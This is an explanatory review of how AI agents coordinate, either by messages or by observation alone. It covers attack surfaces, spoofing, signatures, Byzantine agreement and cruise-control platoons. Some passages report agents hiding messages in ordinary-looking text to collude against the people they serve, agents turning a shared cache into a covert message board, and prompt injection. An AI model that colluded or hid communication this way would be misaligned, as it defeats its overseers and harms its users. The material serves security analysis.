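# Explicit messaging and observation-only coordination among AI agents: efficiency and attack surface

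## Two ways for agents to coordinate, and what an attacker can reach

AI agents that share a road, a warehouse or a code repository have to coordinate their actions. An agent here is any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence, such as an automated car, a drone, a trading program or a language model that can run software. Agents can coordinate by sending each other messages, watching what the others do, or both. Messages often provide more information than observation does, and provide it sooner, but an attacker can forge or block them. An attacker can also deceive an agent that only watches, though this usually takes different methods and a different amount of effort.

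Two automated cars approach a merge, one on the motorway and one on the slip road. If both have radios, the motorway car can broadcast the path it plans to follow over the next few seconds. If neither does, the merging car measures the motorway car's position and speed with cameras and radar and predicts where it will be. The simplest method is to assume that the motorway car will keep its current speed. The motorway car may already have planned to slow down and open a gap, but no sensor can detect that until it slows.

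*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) describes the radio version for lane changes, a closely related case. V2X, "vehicle to everything", is the industry's name for radio links between vehicles and their surroundings. Each car broadcasts its planned path, and nearby cars use it to make their own plans, which they broadcast in turn. A car that needs a gap sends a request every tenth of a second, gives up if no answer comes within one second, and otherwise keeps sending confirmations until the manoeuvre ends. SAE, an engineering standards body, has made plan sharing an optional part of its manoeuvre messages. Its European counterpart, ETSI, was still discussing the same step in 2025, but had decided to allow a planned path in cars' routine status messages.

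### Messages, observation and the ground between

Broadcasting the plan is explicit messaging, in which agents send each other data or text over a dedicated channel. Inferring the plan from the car's motion is observation-only coordination, in which each agent acts on what it senses of the others' behaviour and receives no messages from them. Software agents often coordinate in a third way, by reading and changing shared files, boards, web pages or databases, so that the changes one agent leaves guide another. Biologists call this stigmergy and first described it in termites, which build on what other termites have built. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common forms among language-model agents, including shared documents, code repositories and task queues.

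The boundary between explicit messaging and observation-only coordination is not sharp. A driver who flashes their headlights does so deliberately and means something by it, but other drivers see the flash as they would any other behaviour, and its meaning is uncertain. Under rule 110 of the British Highway Code, drivers may flash their headlights only to let others know that they are there. Under rule 111, nobody should take a flash as an invitation to proceed, presumably because many drivers do.

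Researchers have distinguished explicit from implicit communication in at least three ways. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) adopts an existing definition based on intention, in which communication is explicit when the sender means to share something and implicit when the information is only a by-product of its behaviour. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) finds some signals hard to classify that way, and instead classifies them by whether the receiver can read them directly or has to interpret them. The review *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) distinguishes them by channel, with explicit messages travelling separately from the environment and all implicit communication passing through it.

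For security, the channel is the most useful criterion for separating messaging from observation, because an attacker can jam a radio link whatever the sender intended, and intention is hard to establish in a trained neural network. By this criterion, some deliberate signals count as observation. For example, a car may edge towards the lane marking in order to be seen, but nearby cars detect the movement through their sensors and may misread it. Wittner (2026) notes in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such actions both serve the task and carry information, and that an observer has to learn which movements were signals and which were just driving.

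Shared workspaces make messaging and observation even harder to tell apart. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) repeats a distinction from the study of insects between work that itself prompts more work, such as a half-built column, and separate markers that the animals leave, such as a scent trail. In a code file, a half-finished function is like the column, while a note beside it naming the agent now working on it is like the scent trail and is very nearly a message.

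The coding system in *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) relies on such notes. An agent looks for a task that nobody has taken, writes its own identifier beside it in a shared table, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. It starts work if its identifier is still there, and looks for another task if another agent's identifier has replaced it. Pugachev describes this as coordination without explicit message passing. The description is fair because no agent addresses another, but each entry is still written for other agents to read, so that they leave the task alone.

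A channel can also exist without anyone having meant to build one. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four language-model agents a scratch store that looked private to each but that all four could read and write. None was told that the others existed. Any data that several agents can both read and change is a possible channel, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when agents in its test environments turned a shared package cache into a message board. Abrahamsson and colleagues also use Lowe and colleagues' distinction between signalling, where a trace carries information about the agent that left it, and listening, where the trace changes the agent that reads it. Signalling may occur without listening, but an attacker who plants a false trace needs it to affect the agent that reads it.

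### From sender to receiver

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can feed something into it or take something from it. Tracing how information moves through the system reveals those points.

An attacker can interfere with a message from the motorway car at each stage of its path. The car's satellite receiver and other sensors measure position and speed, and an internal network carries the values to a radio unit, which assembles, signs and transmits the message. The signal travels through the air to the merging car's radio. Software in that car checks the message, and the planning program uses it to choose a speed.

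An attacker may corrupt the sender's data before any message exists. Counterfeit satellite signals make an uncompromised car compute and report a false position. An attacker with access to the car's internal network, perhaps through a diagnostic port, can alter values before they reach the radio. *SECREDAS* (2023) describes how the radio unit, unable to detect that the data is false, puts a valid signature on it.

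An attacker on the channel can listen, send false messages, or record a genuine message and replay it at another time or place. The attacker can also jam the channel, so that messages arrive late or not at all. Delay matters on the road, where cars send their basic status ten times a second and a braking warning that arrives a second late may be worthless.

The receiver is exposed because it must process whatever comes in. A flood of messages can use up its computing time. Strict filtering can also cause an accident if it discards a real emergency warning in order to stop a fake one, a problem that *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) puts at the centre of its proposed defence. Receivers that run on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it and the model treats the text as an instruction.

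Information takes a shorter path when agents coordinate by observation. As the motorway car moves, the merging car's sensors register light or radar waves reflected off it, and software detects the car, tracks it and predicts where it will go. An attacker has no sending radio to break into, but can still attack through the sensors or through the motorway car's behaviour.

*Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) lists satellite, radar, ultrasonic and lidar sensors (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) among the targets of false signals, and all but lidar among the targets of jamming. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace sensor attacks through the rest of the vehicle and stress that a successful attack on one component need not harm the whole. For example, when an attacker's laser creates a phantom car in the lidar data, the planner brakes for it only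 if the phantom still appears after the software combines lidar with camera images, lasts over many frames, and seems close or on a conflicting path.

The attacker's other option is to mislead the victim by driving, which requires no electronics. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes an attack in which the adversary's car follows a path that is physically possible and looks like normal driving. Its small movements lead the victim's prediction software to expect a lane change that never happens, and the victim brakes. The sensor readings are all accurate and the error arises in the prediction, so better sensors alone would not remove it.

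An attacker can send a false message from any transmitter within range and reach every receiver there at once, whereas faking a movement requires a vehicle on the spot and deceives only those who can see it. This is the main reason to expect messages to widen the attack surface. A car that gains a radio also keeps its cameras, so the radio adds entry points without removing the old ones. However, the car can also check messages against its sensors, for instance by seeing whether its radar detects anything at a reported position.

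An attacker can reach agents in a shared workspace through anything they read there. Anyone who can write to the file or database can leave a trace, and the agents that read it may be unable to tell who left it. In the store that Abrahamsson and colleagues built, entries did not name their author, so an agent could not tell its own notes from another's.

### What a signature proves

An attacker's success with false messages depends mainly on credentials. An outsider has no valid credentials in the network, while an insider controls an agent that has them, so the insider's false messages pass authentication, the check on who sent a message. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) describes insiders as having authorised access and using it in a way that whoever granted it did not approve. An outsider can become an insider. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under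 Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) notes that many attacks on roadside radio units start from outside, but a compromised unit then behaves like an insider.

Spoofing means making a receiver accept a false identity, message or sensor reading as real. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many agents. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* describes how this threatens computer networks that rely on redundancy for protection, since asking ten machines instead of one doesn't help if the same person runs all ten. In one variant in *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026), a single car reports a traffic jam on an empty lane by inventing a column of vehicles.

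The standard defence against false identities is the digital signature. The sender holds a private key, which it must keep secret, and publishes a matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the official US specification, describes the steps. The sender's computer condenses the message into a short digest and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The receiver recomputes the digest from the message it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If the message has been changed, the digest is different and the check fails. In vehicle networks, each message also carries a certificate from an authority confirming that the public key belongs to an enrolled device.

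A valid signature therefore gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since, as NIST's *Digital Signatures* states. Strictly, the first assurance is only that someone with the private key signed it, and that could be a thief who copied the key.

The signature does not prove that the content is true. If the motorway car reports hard braking while it cruises at constant speed, the signature on the report is still valid. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) calls a message bogus if its signature is flawed, and spurious if its signature is proper but its content is false. Receivers can reject bogus messages by checking the signature. For spurious ones they need misbehaviour detection, which checks whether the content of an authenticated message is plausible, for example whether the car could have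 covered the reported distance.

A signature alone also does not show that a message is fresh, because a recorded copy carries the same signature as the original. Senders therefore include the time in what they sign. Signatures do not protect against jamming.

Signatures still help considerably, because they force anyone who wants to inject messages to obtain valid credentials first, as *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) observes. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Shahariar and Phillips, 2025) adds that cryptography can stop outsiders but cannot by itself stop insiders. Many networks also give each sender a trust score, but a sender with a good record can still lie. Nor do certificates fully prevent Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as several senders. To protect drivers' privacy, the North American system issues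 each car a set of short-lived certificates under pseudonyms, so one car legitimately holds several identities. An attacker who extracts these certificates might use several at once unless the system prevents it.

A car's movement carries no digital signature or equivalent, so an observing agent must judge from sensor data alone whether the car is there and what it will do next.

### What is at stake

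Spoofing is the first concern on roads, where a false message or sensor reading can trigger the brakes. Collusion is a risk even when every message is genuine. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, describes agents that hide messages to each other inside ordinary-looking text and cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve. Removing the channel does not fully remove this danger, because agents can still collude tacitly, reaching an outcome that harms others by reacting to each other's visible conduct, without an agreement. The remaining risk is that a compromise spreads. When one agent's output is another's input, whoever controls the first agent can use it to attack the second, and Schroeder de Witt likens the result to a computer worm. A compromise can spread through a shared workspace as well as through direct messages.

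A message can announce a decision before any movement reveals it, which saves time. It can also convey information that the receiver's own sensors can't reach. Sharing sensor data between vehicles, known as collaborative perception, can tell a car merging with a blocked view about traffic it can't see. Agents that state their plans or claim their tasks are also less likely to get in each other's way, such as by heading for the same gap in traffic or writing the same function twice. Messaging has drawbacks even without an attacker. *Resilient robot teams* (2022) lists bandwidth, expense and delay, and notes that observation has a more limited range.

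Each kind of evidence about this tradeoff has strengths and limits. A mathematical result holds wherever its assumptions hold, and it can precisely define the break-even attack rate, the share of the time under attack at which explicit messaging loses its advantage over observation. It does not establish whether a real system meets the assumptions. Road tests can compare adaptive cruise control, which uses only the car's own sensors, with the cooperative kind, which also uses data from other vehicles. These tests include real delays that the equations omit, but they usually involve few cars and no attacker. Simulations can include attacks that nobody would try on a public road, but they simplify the radios and sensors. Experiments with trained teams, language-model agents and artificial markets can switch a channel on and off and hold the rest constant, though the results may depend on the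 task and the model. Reports of real incidents prove that an attack is possible outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because nobody counts the systems that an attacker left alone or entered unnoticed.

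## Mathematical results on messages, observation and lies

The standard model of agents that share a goal but not their observations is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The process runs for T steps, and at each step the world is in one state from a set S. With two agents, each receives its own observation, from a set Ω₁ or Ω₂, and chooses an action from a set A₁ or A₂. A table P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. A second table, Z, gives the probability of each pair of observations, and a function R gives the shared reward. The full model is the list ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, Z, T⟩.

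An agent's policy δᵢ assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might have made so far: δᵢ(o₁, …, oₜ) = a. The task is to find the pair of policies (δ₁, δ₂) with the highest expected total reward. The Dec-POMDP describes observation-only coordination, since the model has no messages but an agent's observations may include its partner's movements.

### What honest messages save

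Even small problems have a huge number of possible policies. An agent that makes five yes-or-no observations and picks one of two actions after each can face 62 sequences of observations. That gives it 2⁶² policies, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, and the right one depends on its partner's policy.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no method avoids this difficulty in general. Problems are grouped into complexity classes by the time or memory they need, and a problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Planning for one agent that sees the whole state is complete for P, the problems solvable in time polynomial in their size. If that agent sees only part of the state, planning is complete for PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For two agents with separate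 views, it is complete for NEXP, the problems for which a guessed solution can be checked in exponential time. P and NEXP are provably different, so no algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

The NEXP-completeness result is for problems with fewer steps than states, and longer problems are at least as hard. The result also holds when the two agents' observations would together reveal the whole state, so the difficulty can come entirely from the information being split between them.

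The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a board too large to write out and rules about which tiles may lie side by side. In the simpler version that Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman published in 2000, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The agents lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same legal tiling, for example if they name different tiles for the same square. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of not losing a point only if both have memorised the same legal tiling of the entire board. If they could tell each other their squares, they would only need to name two tiles that fit together.

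Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the model. At each step the agents observe, send messages, update their beliefs and then act. Sending a message may reduce the team's reward, and can increase it only by changing what the receivers do. The table gives Pynadath and Tambe's results on how hard it is to find the best policies.

| | Each agent sees the whole state | Observations together reveal the state | Part of the state stays hidden | No agent observes anything |
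|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages at any cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

With free messages, planning for a team is no harder than planning for one agent, because the agents can send each other everything they observe. They then all hold the same information, and one plan covers them all. Pynadath and Tambe prove that no other messaging policy does better than sending everything, because a fully informed team can still choose whatever its members would have done if they had heard less or been lied to. Messages make no difference when every agent already sees the whole state or when none sees anything.

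The middle row covers every possible penalty for sending messages, including penalties so high that the team stays silent. The proof of hardness relies on that silent case, so it does not show that a small penalty makes every problem hard. The complexity classes measure how hard it is to find the best policy, not how well that policy performs. For example, switching off all of a team's sensors moves its planning problem from NEXP to NP but makes its results worse.

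When messages have a cost, an agent has to decide which ones are worth sending. In STEAM, a teamwork program that Tambe developed, an agent announces that the team has reached its goal if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that some teammates have not noticed, C_mt is the cost of the resulting confusion and C_c is the cost of the message. If τ is 0.2 and C_mt is 10, the agent sends the message if it costs less than 2. Pynadath and Tambe derived a more exact rule, which compares the team's expected reward with and without the message over every possible future. Applying it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Compared with this rule, STEAM sent too many messages in a significant range of settings.

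In this model every message arrives instantly and correctly, and every agent wants the same thing. The results are therefore an upper limit on what messages can contribute when delay, loss or attack is possible.

### The break-even attack rate

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of an attacker. Agent A sees a coin land, and agent B, who cannot see it, must name the side facing up. B scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With an honest message from A, B always scores 1. If B only watches A, whose behaviour indicates the correct side nine times in ten, B scores 0.9 on average. If an attacker substitutes a false message and B follows it, B always scores 0.

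Let M be the value of honest messages, O the value of observation and F the value of false messages, and let the attacker falsify messages in a share q of cases. With messages, B scores (1 − q)M + qF on average. This equals O when M − q(M − F) = O, which gives the break-even attack rate:

q* = (M − O)/(M − F)

The numerator is how much an honest message improves B's score over watching, and the denominator is how much B's score drops when a message is false instead of honest. Here q* is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0), or 0.1, so B does better by watching once more than one message in ten is false. B can tolerate a larger share of false messages when observation is less accurate. If B learns nothing by watching, O falls to 0.5, the score for guessing, and q* rises to 0.5.

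False messages don't always cause total failure. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly perfect success with unrestricted messages in a simple simulated traffic junction, and a drop of about 60 per cent when an attacker corrupts them. Taking M as 1 and F as 0.4, and keeping O at 0.9, gives a q* of about 0.17. Jamming does even less harm if B notices the silence at once and goes back to watching. F then equals O and q* is 1, so jamming can cancel the benefit of the channel but can't make B worse off than an agent without one. Jamming can leave B worse off, however, if B has come to depend on messages, for instance by driving closer to the car ahead than would be safe with its own sensors alone.

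Checking messages also helps. If B recognises half of the false messages and watches A instead, the average value of an attacked message rises from 0 to 0.45 and q* rises from 0.1 to about 0.18, assuming B never rejects an honest message.

Attackers can also deceive observation. Suppose that they do so in a share r of cases and that B then scores G. Watching is now worth (1 − r)O + rG, and the break-even rate becomes:

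q* = (M − O + r(O − G))/(M − F)

When r = 0.1 and G = 0, q* in the original example rises from 0.1 to 0.19. The comparison therefore depends on two attack rates, and measuring only one does little to settle it.

The formula applies to an agent that obeys every message. An agent that knew q could ignore the channel whenever q was above q*, and would never score below 0.9. Real agents seldom know q, so they can lose by trusting a channel that is worse than they believe.

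A more serious problem is that attackers choose which messages to falsify. Suppose B makes 1,000 decisions, of which 990 are worth one point each and ten are worth 100 points each. An attacker who falsifies only the ten important messages has an attack rate of 1 per cent, far below the break-even rate of 10 per cent. Yet B earns only 990 points by using messages, against an expected 1,791 by watching. Weighted by points, the attack rate is about 50 per cent. Any estimate of q that counts all messages equally can be wrong by this much.

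The average score also doesn't show how often all the agents fail together. If ten agents watch A and each errs independently one time in ten, all ten err together once in ten billion rounds. If all ten instead obey one broadcast that is false one time in ten, they all err together one time in ten. The average score is 0.9 in both cases. The independence assumption favors observation here, because a feint that all ten can see may fool many of them at once.

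### Senders with interests of their own

In the coin example, A and B want the same thing and only an intruder lies. Agents with different owners may have their own reasons to distort the truth. Economists study this case as cheap talk, in which the receiver can't verify a message and sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed how much information such messages can still convey.

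Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple case in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT. The sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, for example the time a delivery robot needs at a shared doorway. The receiver hears a message and chooses an action a, here how long it will leave the doorway free. The receiver wants a to equal θ, but the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias, here the little extra time it wants beyond what it needs. Each loses the square of the distance between a and what it wants. The sender speaks once, the receiver acts once, and the receiver knows b.

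Exact reports can't last in this setting. If the receiver believed them, the sender would report θ + b to get what it wanted, so the receiver would stop believing them. Vague reports can last, because the sender can exaggerate only by switching to a different category, which may move the receiver's choice further than the sender wants. Suppose the only messages are "short" and "long", and b is 0.1. The boundary between them must then be 0.3. The receiver chooses the midpoint of the range each message covers, which is 0.15 for "short" and 0.65 for "long". A sender at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it gains nothing by switching. Every sender below 0.3 prefers "short" and every sender above it prefers "long", so both messages are honest.

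Because the same balance holds at every boundary, each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If the first range has length x, then N ranges have a total length of Nx + 2N(N − 1)b. This total must equal 1 and x must be positive, so N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven messages, and a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. At 0.25 or more, no message carries any information.

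Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages take this form for a much wider family of preferences, and that under some further assumptions they become more informative as the two sides' preferences converge. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

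There is also always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, even if their interests match perfectly. If their interests are directly opposed, no equilibrium does better. A channel from a known enemy is therefore useless, but harmless to a receiver that reasons correctly. The damage in the coin example requires B to be wrong about who is speaking or what they want, which is the mistake insiders exploit.

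*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and communication in which agents may withhold information but cannot lie at the other. Movement is plausibly between the two, since a car that fakes a lane change has to steer towards the lane and may lose time or hit something. A signed message is still close to cheap talk, because a signature alone adds no penalty for lying. Punishing detected lies, for example by revoking the sender's certificate, would make lying less attractive.

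### Telling two receivers different things

A liar with several receivers can also send each of them a different message. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) models this with generals, some of them traitors, who communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. Computer scientists have since used "Byzantine" for any component that may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously.

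Three agents cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will act alike if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose A commands B and C. In one scenario, A is loyal and orders both to attack, but C is a traitor and tells B that the order was to retreat. B must attack, because its loyal commander ordered it. In another scenario, A is the traitor and tells B to attack and C to retreat. C, who is loyal, reports "retreat" to B. B has received the same messages as before, so it attacks again. By the same reasoning, C must follow A's order to retreat whatever B reports, so the two loyal agents do opposite things.

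With unsigned messages, tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 agents. Four agents can handle one traitor if the lieutenants tell each other what order they received and follow the majority. If commander A is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order from both A and the other loyal lieutenant, so it wins two to one. If A is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they all end up with the same three reports and reach the same result. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, where the loyal lieutenants only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

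Lamport and colleagues state that unforgeable signatures remove the limit, making the problem solvable for any number of generals and traitors. If A signs its orders, C cannot invent an order from A. If A signs two conflicting orders, B and C discover this when they compare them and can both fall back on an agreed default. The loyal agents will still all carry out a bad order if a traitor signs the same one for everyone.

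The solution for unsigned messages also assumes that the network delivers every message unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when an expected message has not come. A jammer can violate the first assumption, and the last requires a limit on how long delivery can take.

An action in full view also stops A from giving B and C different accounts. If A is a car and it brakes, B and C both see it slow down, so C can't persuade B that A sped up. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, call telling different parties different things equivocation. They note that a broadcast channel that everyone hears has the same effect as a visible action. With such a channel, the agents can reach agreement if their total number n is more than twice the number of faulty agents f, instead of more than three times, so three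 agents can tolerate one liar.

This protection lasts only while all the agents see the same thing. A lorry may hide A from C, and an attacker who aims a laser at one car's lidar can make that car see something the others don't. The protection also doesn't help against a feint that deceives all the observers in the same way.

Designers have tried to give messages the same property with trusted hardware that prevents a sender from contradicting itself, a guarantee called non-equivocation. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) studies asynchronous networks, where every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long. It proves that non-equivocation alone does not reduce the number of agents needed, which remains above 3f. Signatures alone do not reduce it either, but with both together, 2f + 1 agents are enough.

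Non-equivocation alone is not enough. Suppose that A honestly sends a message to B and C, but the network delays C's copy. B is faulty and behaves towards C as if A had sent something else. The hardware doesn't block this lie because B has not contradicted itself. C can't check what A sent, and can't wait for A indefinitely because A may have crashed. C therefore accepts B's version and ends up disagreeing with A about what A sent.

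Signatures alone fail when the network can delay messages. A signs one message for B and a different one for C, and nothing B and C send each other arrives until both have decided. The signed solution that Lamport and colleagues describe works because their generals' messages reach each other in time. The braking car avoids both problems because B and C see it directly at about the same moment, so neither depends on the other's report.

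With both tools, Clement and colleagues can convert any protocol that tolerates f crashed agents into one that tolerates f lying agents, without adding agents. Each sender numbers its messages and attaches the signed history that led to them. The receiver replays that history to check that an honest agent would have sent the same messages. Clement and colleagues concede that replaying nearly the whole execution is impractical without further optimisation. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) adds that in asynchronous systems the combination tolerates any faulty minority only for a weak form of agreement. The strong form, in which only the inputs of honest agents count as valid, needs more agents. In a synchronous network, signatures and an honest majority are enough even for the strong form.

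A shared workspace can provide non-equivocation without special messaging hardware. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) uses shared memory in which each agent has entries that only it can write but all agents can read. A writer could still change an entry between two readings, so the paper adds a protocol that gives all correct readers the same value as long as a majority of agents is honest. The scratch store in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues had no entries reserved for a single writer, so it did not meet the protocol's starting condition.

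### Robots that see each other but cannot speak

One branch of theory studies what identical robots can do by sight alone, without messages. It builds on Suzuki and Yamashita's work of 1999 and usually models the robots as points on a plane that all run the same program. Each robot repeats a cycle called Look-Compute-Move, in which it takes a snapshot of where the others are, computes a destination from it and moves there. *Autonomous Mobile Robots on a Computing Field* (2026) describes the robots as having no identifiers, no explicit means of communication and no memory from one cycle to the next. These restrictions make many tasks provably impossible. For example, identical robots with deterministic programs cannot break a symmetrical arrangement.

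Timing matters as much as what the robots can see. *Efficient Self-stabilizing Simulations of Energy-Restricted Mobile Robots by Asynchronous Luminous Mobile Robots* (2024) distinguishes two settings. In the synchronous setting, some or all of the robots wake in each round and complete one full cycle together. In the asynchronous setting, the robots share no clock, and each may wait any finite time between looking and moving, so a robot may act on a snapshot that is long out of date. Some papers use an intermediate setting in which no robot looks while another is moving.

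The difficulty appears even in the synchronous setting when two robots have to meet. If each moves to the midpoint between them, they meet when both wake together, but when they wake one at a time, each move only halves the distance. If each moves to where the other stands, they meet when one wakes alone but swap places when both wake. A robot can't see whether its partner is awake or remember what happened last time, so it has no basis for choosing between the rules.

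Theorists have therefore given the robots a coloured light, an idea that *Mutual Visibility by Luminous Robots Without Collisions* (2015) credits to Peleg and describes as a weak form of explicit communication. The light can show a fixed number of colours and keeps its colour between cycles. A light with only one colour is the same as no light. Das and colleagues studied these robots, and *Efficient Self-stabilizing Simulations of Energy-Restricted Mobile Robots by Asynchronous Luminous Mobile Robots* calls it an important result that robots with lights are strictly more powerful than robots without lights or memory, which means that a few bits per cycle allow some tasks that are otherwise impossible.

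A robot that can see its own light gains memory as well as communication, so communication does not explain all of the benefit. *Optimal Rendezvous L-Algorithms for Asynchronous Mobile Robots with External-Lights* (2018) separates the two effects by distinguishing internal lights, which only the robot itself can see and which therefore provide only memory, from external lights, which only other robots can see and which therefore provide only communication. Lights also have a security advantage over private radio messages, because a robot can't show different colours to two neighbours looking at the same moment, although it can still show both the wrong colour.

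Faults are harder to tolerate without messages or memory. In the gathering problem, all the correct robots must end up at one point. *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* (2016) reports a theorem by Agmon and Peleg that no deterministic program can solve this for three robots, one of them Byzantine, if the only timing guarantee is that every robot keeps getting its turn. The paper extends the result to randomized programs, even when the robots move one at a time in a fixed order.

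The apparent conflict with the finding that three agents can tolerate one liar if everyone sees the same actions is probably explained by whether observers can identify and remember the liar. Agents on a broadcast channel know who sent each message and can keep a record of it. Robots without names or memory can watch a traitor sabotage one meeting after another, but at the next snapshot they can't tell which robot it was.

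## Road tests of cars that talk and cars that only watch

Researchers can compare messaging with observation on real roads by studying how cars follow each other. Carmakers already sell adaptive cruise control (ACC), which relies only on observation, and researchers have fitted radios to production cars to build a cooperative version (CACC) that also uses messages. Their tests measure how closely the cars can follow each other and how the cars further back respond when the first car slows down.

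### What the controllers measure

An ACC car measures the distance to the car ahead with radar or lidar, and its own speed with its own instruments. The driver chooses a time gap, which is how long the car would take to cover that distance at its current speed. The controller multiplies the time gap by the speed to get a target distance, then speeds the car up or slows it down to reach that target. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a time gap of 1.1 seconds gives a target distance of 33 metres. If the radar measures 30 metres, the car is too close and slows.

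Carmakers keep their control programs secret, so researchers infer them from how the cars drive. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, approximate an ACC car with this equation:

acceleration = k₁(d − d₀ − hv) + k₂(u − v)

Here d is the distance to the car ahead, d₀ is the distance when both cars stand still, h is the time gap, v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong distance and to a difference in speed. The full model also delays d and u, because sensors take time to produce a reading.

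A CACC car keeps its sensors and adds a radio. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* (Milanés, Shladover and colleagues, 2014) describes a controller with three parts. The first uses the target speed that the car ahead has just sent to its own engine and brakes as the follower's starting point. The second corrects the gap to the car ahead. The third corrects the follower's position relative to the leader of the platoon, the line of cars driving together. This correction is less than half as strong as the second, because the car directly ahead is the one the follower might hit.

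Radio gives a car the target speed of the car ahead before that car has begun to change speed. In the model that Milanés and colleagues fitted to their test cars, a car first responds almost 0.3 seconds after a braking command. Information about the leader's motion is more useful to cars farther back. In a line of ACC cars, the fourth car can't react to the leader until the second and third have each reacted in turn, whereas a radio message from the leader reaches all of them at once.

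Earlier information makes a shorter gap safer. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (Shang and Wang, 2026) uses this rule: if two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the time gap must be at least as long as the follower's response delay. The follower continues at full speed during that delay, then needs the same distance to stop as the car ahead. *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews European road tests in which ACC cars took between 0.6 and 3.7 seconds to respond. Under the rule, those response times leave little margin for a 0.6-second gap, although they describe ordinary following and production cars have separate emergency braking.

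### How a small slowdown grows

Even in a platoon that avoids collisions, light braking at the front becomes a traffic jam at the back if each car slows slightly more than the one ahead. A platoon is string stable if disturbances do not grow in this way.

Suppose the speed of the car ahead rises and falls in a regular wave of frequency ω. After a while the follower's speed rises and falls at the same frequency, but by a different amount. The transfer function Γ describes how the follower's speed variation relates to that of the car ahead, and its magnitude |Γ(jω)| is the ratio of the two amounts. The platoon is string stable if

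|Γ(jω)| ≤ 1 for every frequency ω.

For the ACC equation above, without sensor delay, the squared ratio is

|Γ(jω)|² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁h + k₂)²ω²)

This stays at or below 1 for every ω exactly when

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

which also follows from the general condition in Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*. Sensor delay makes the condition harder to meet.

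A car that keeps a fixed distance has no time gap, so h is 0 and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 2, which no choice of k₁ and k₂ can satisfy. The physical reason is that the follower must recover any distance it loses by reacting late. If the car ahead slows from 30 to 27 m/s and stays there, a follower that has to keep exactly 20 metres responds slightly late and gets too close. It can restore the distance only by driving slower than 27 m/s for a while, and the third car then has to go slower still. With a time gap of one second, the target distance shrinks by 3 metres when the speed falls by 3 m/s, so the follower can lose up to 3 metres without having to recover them.

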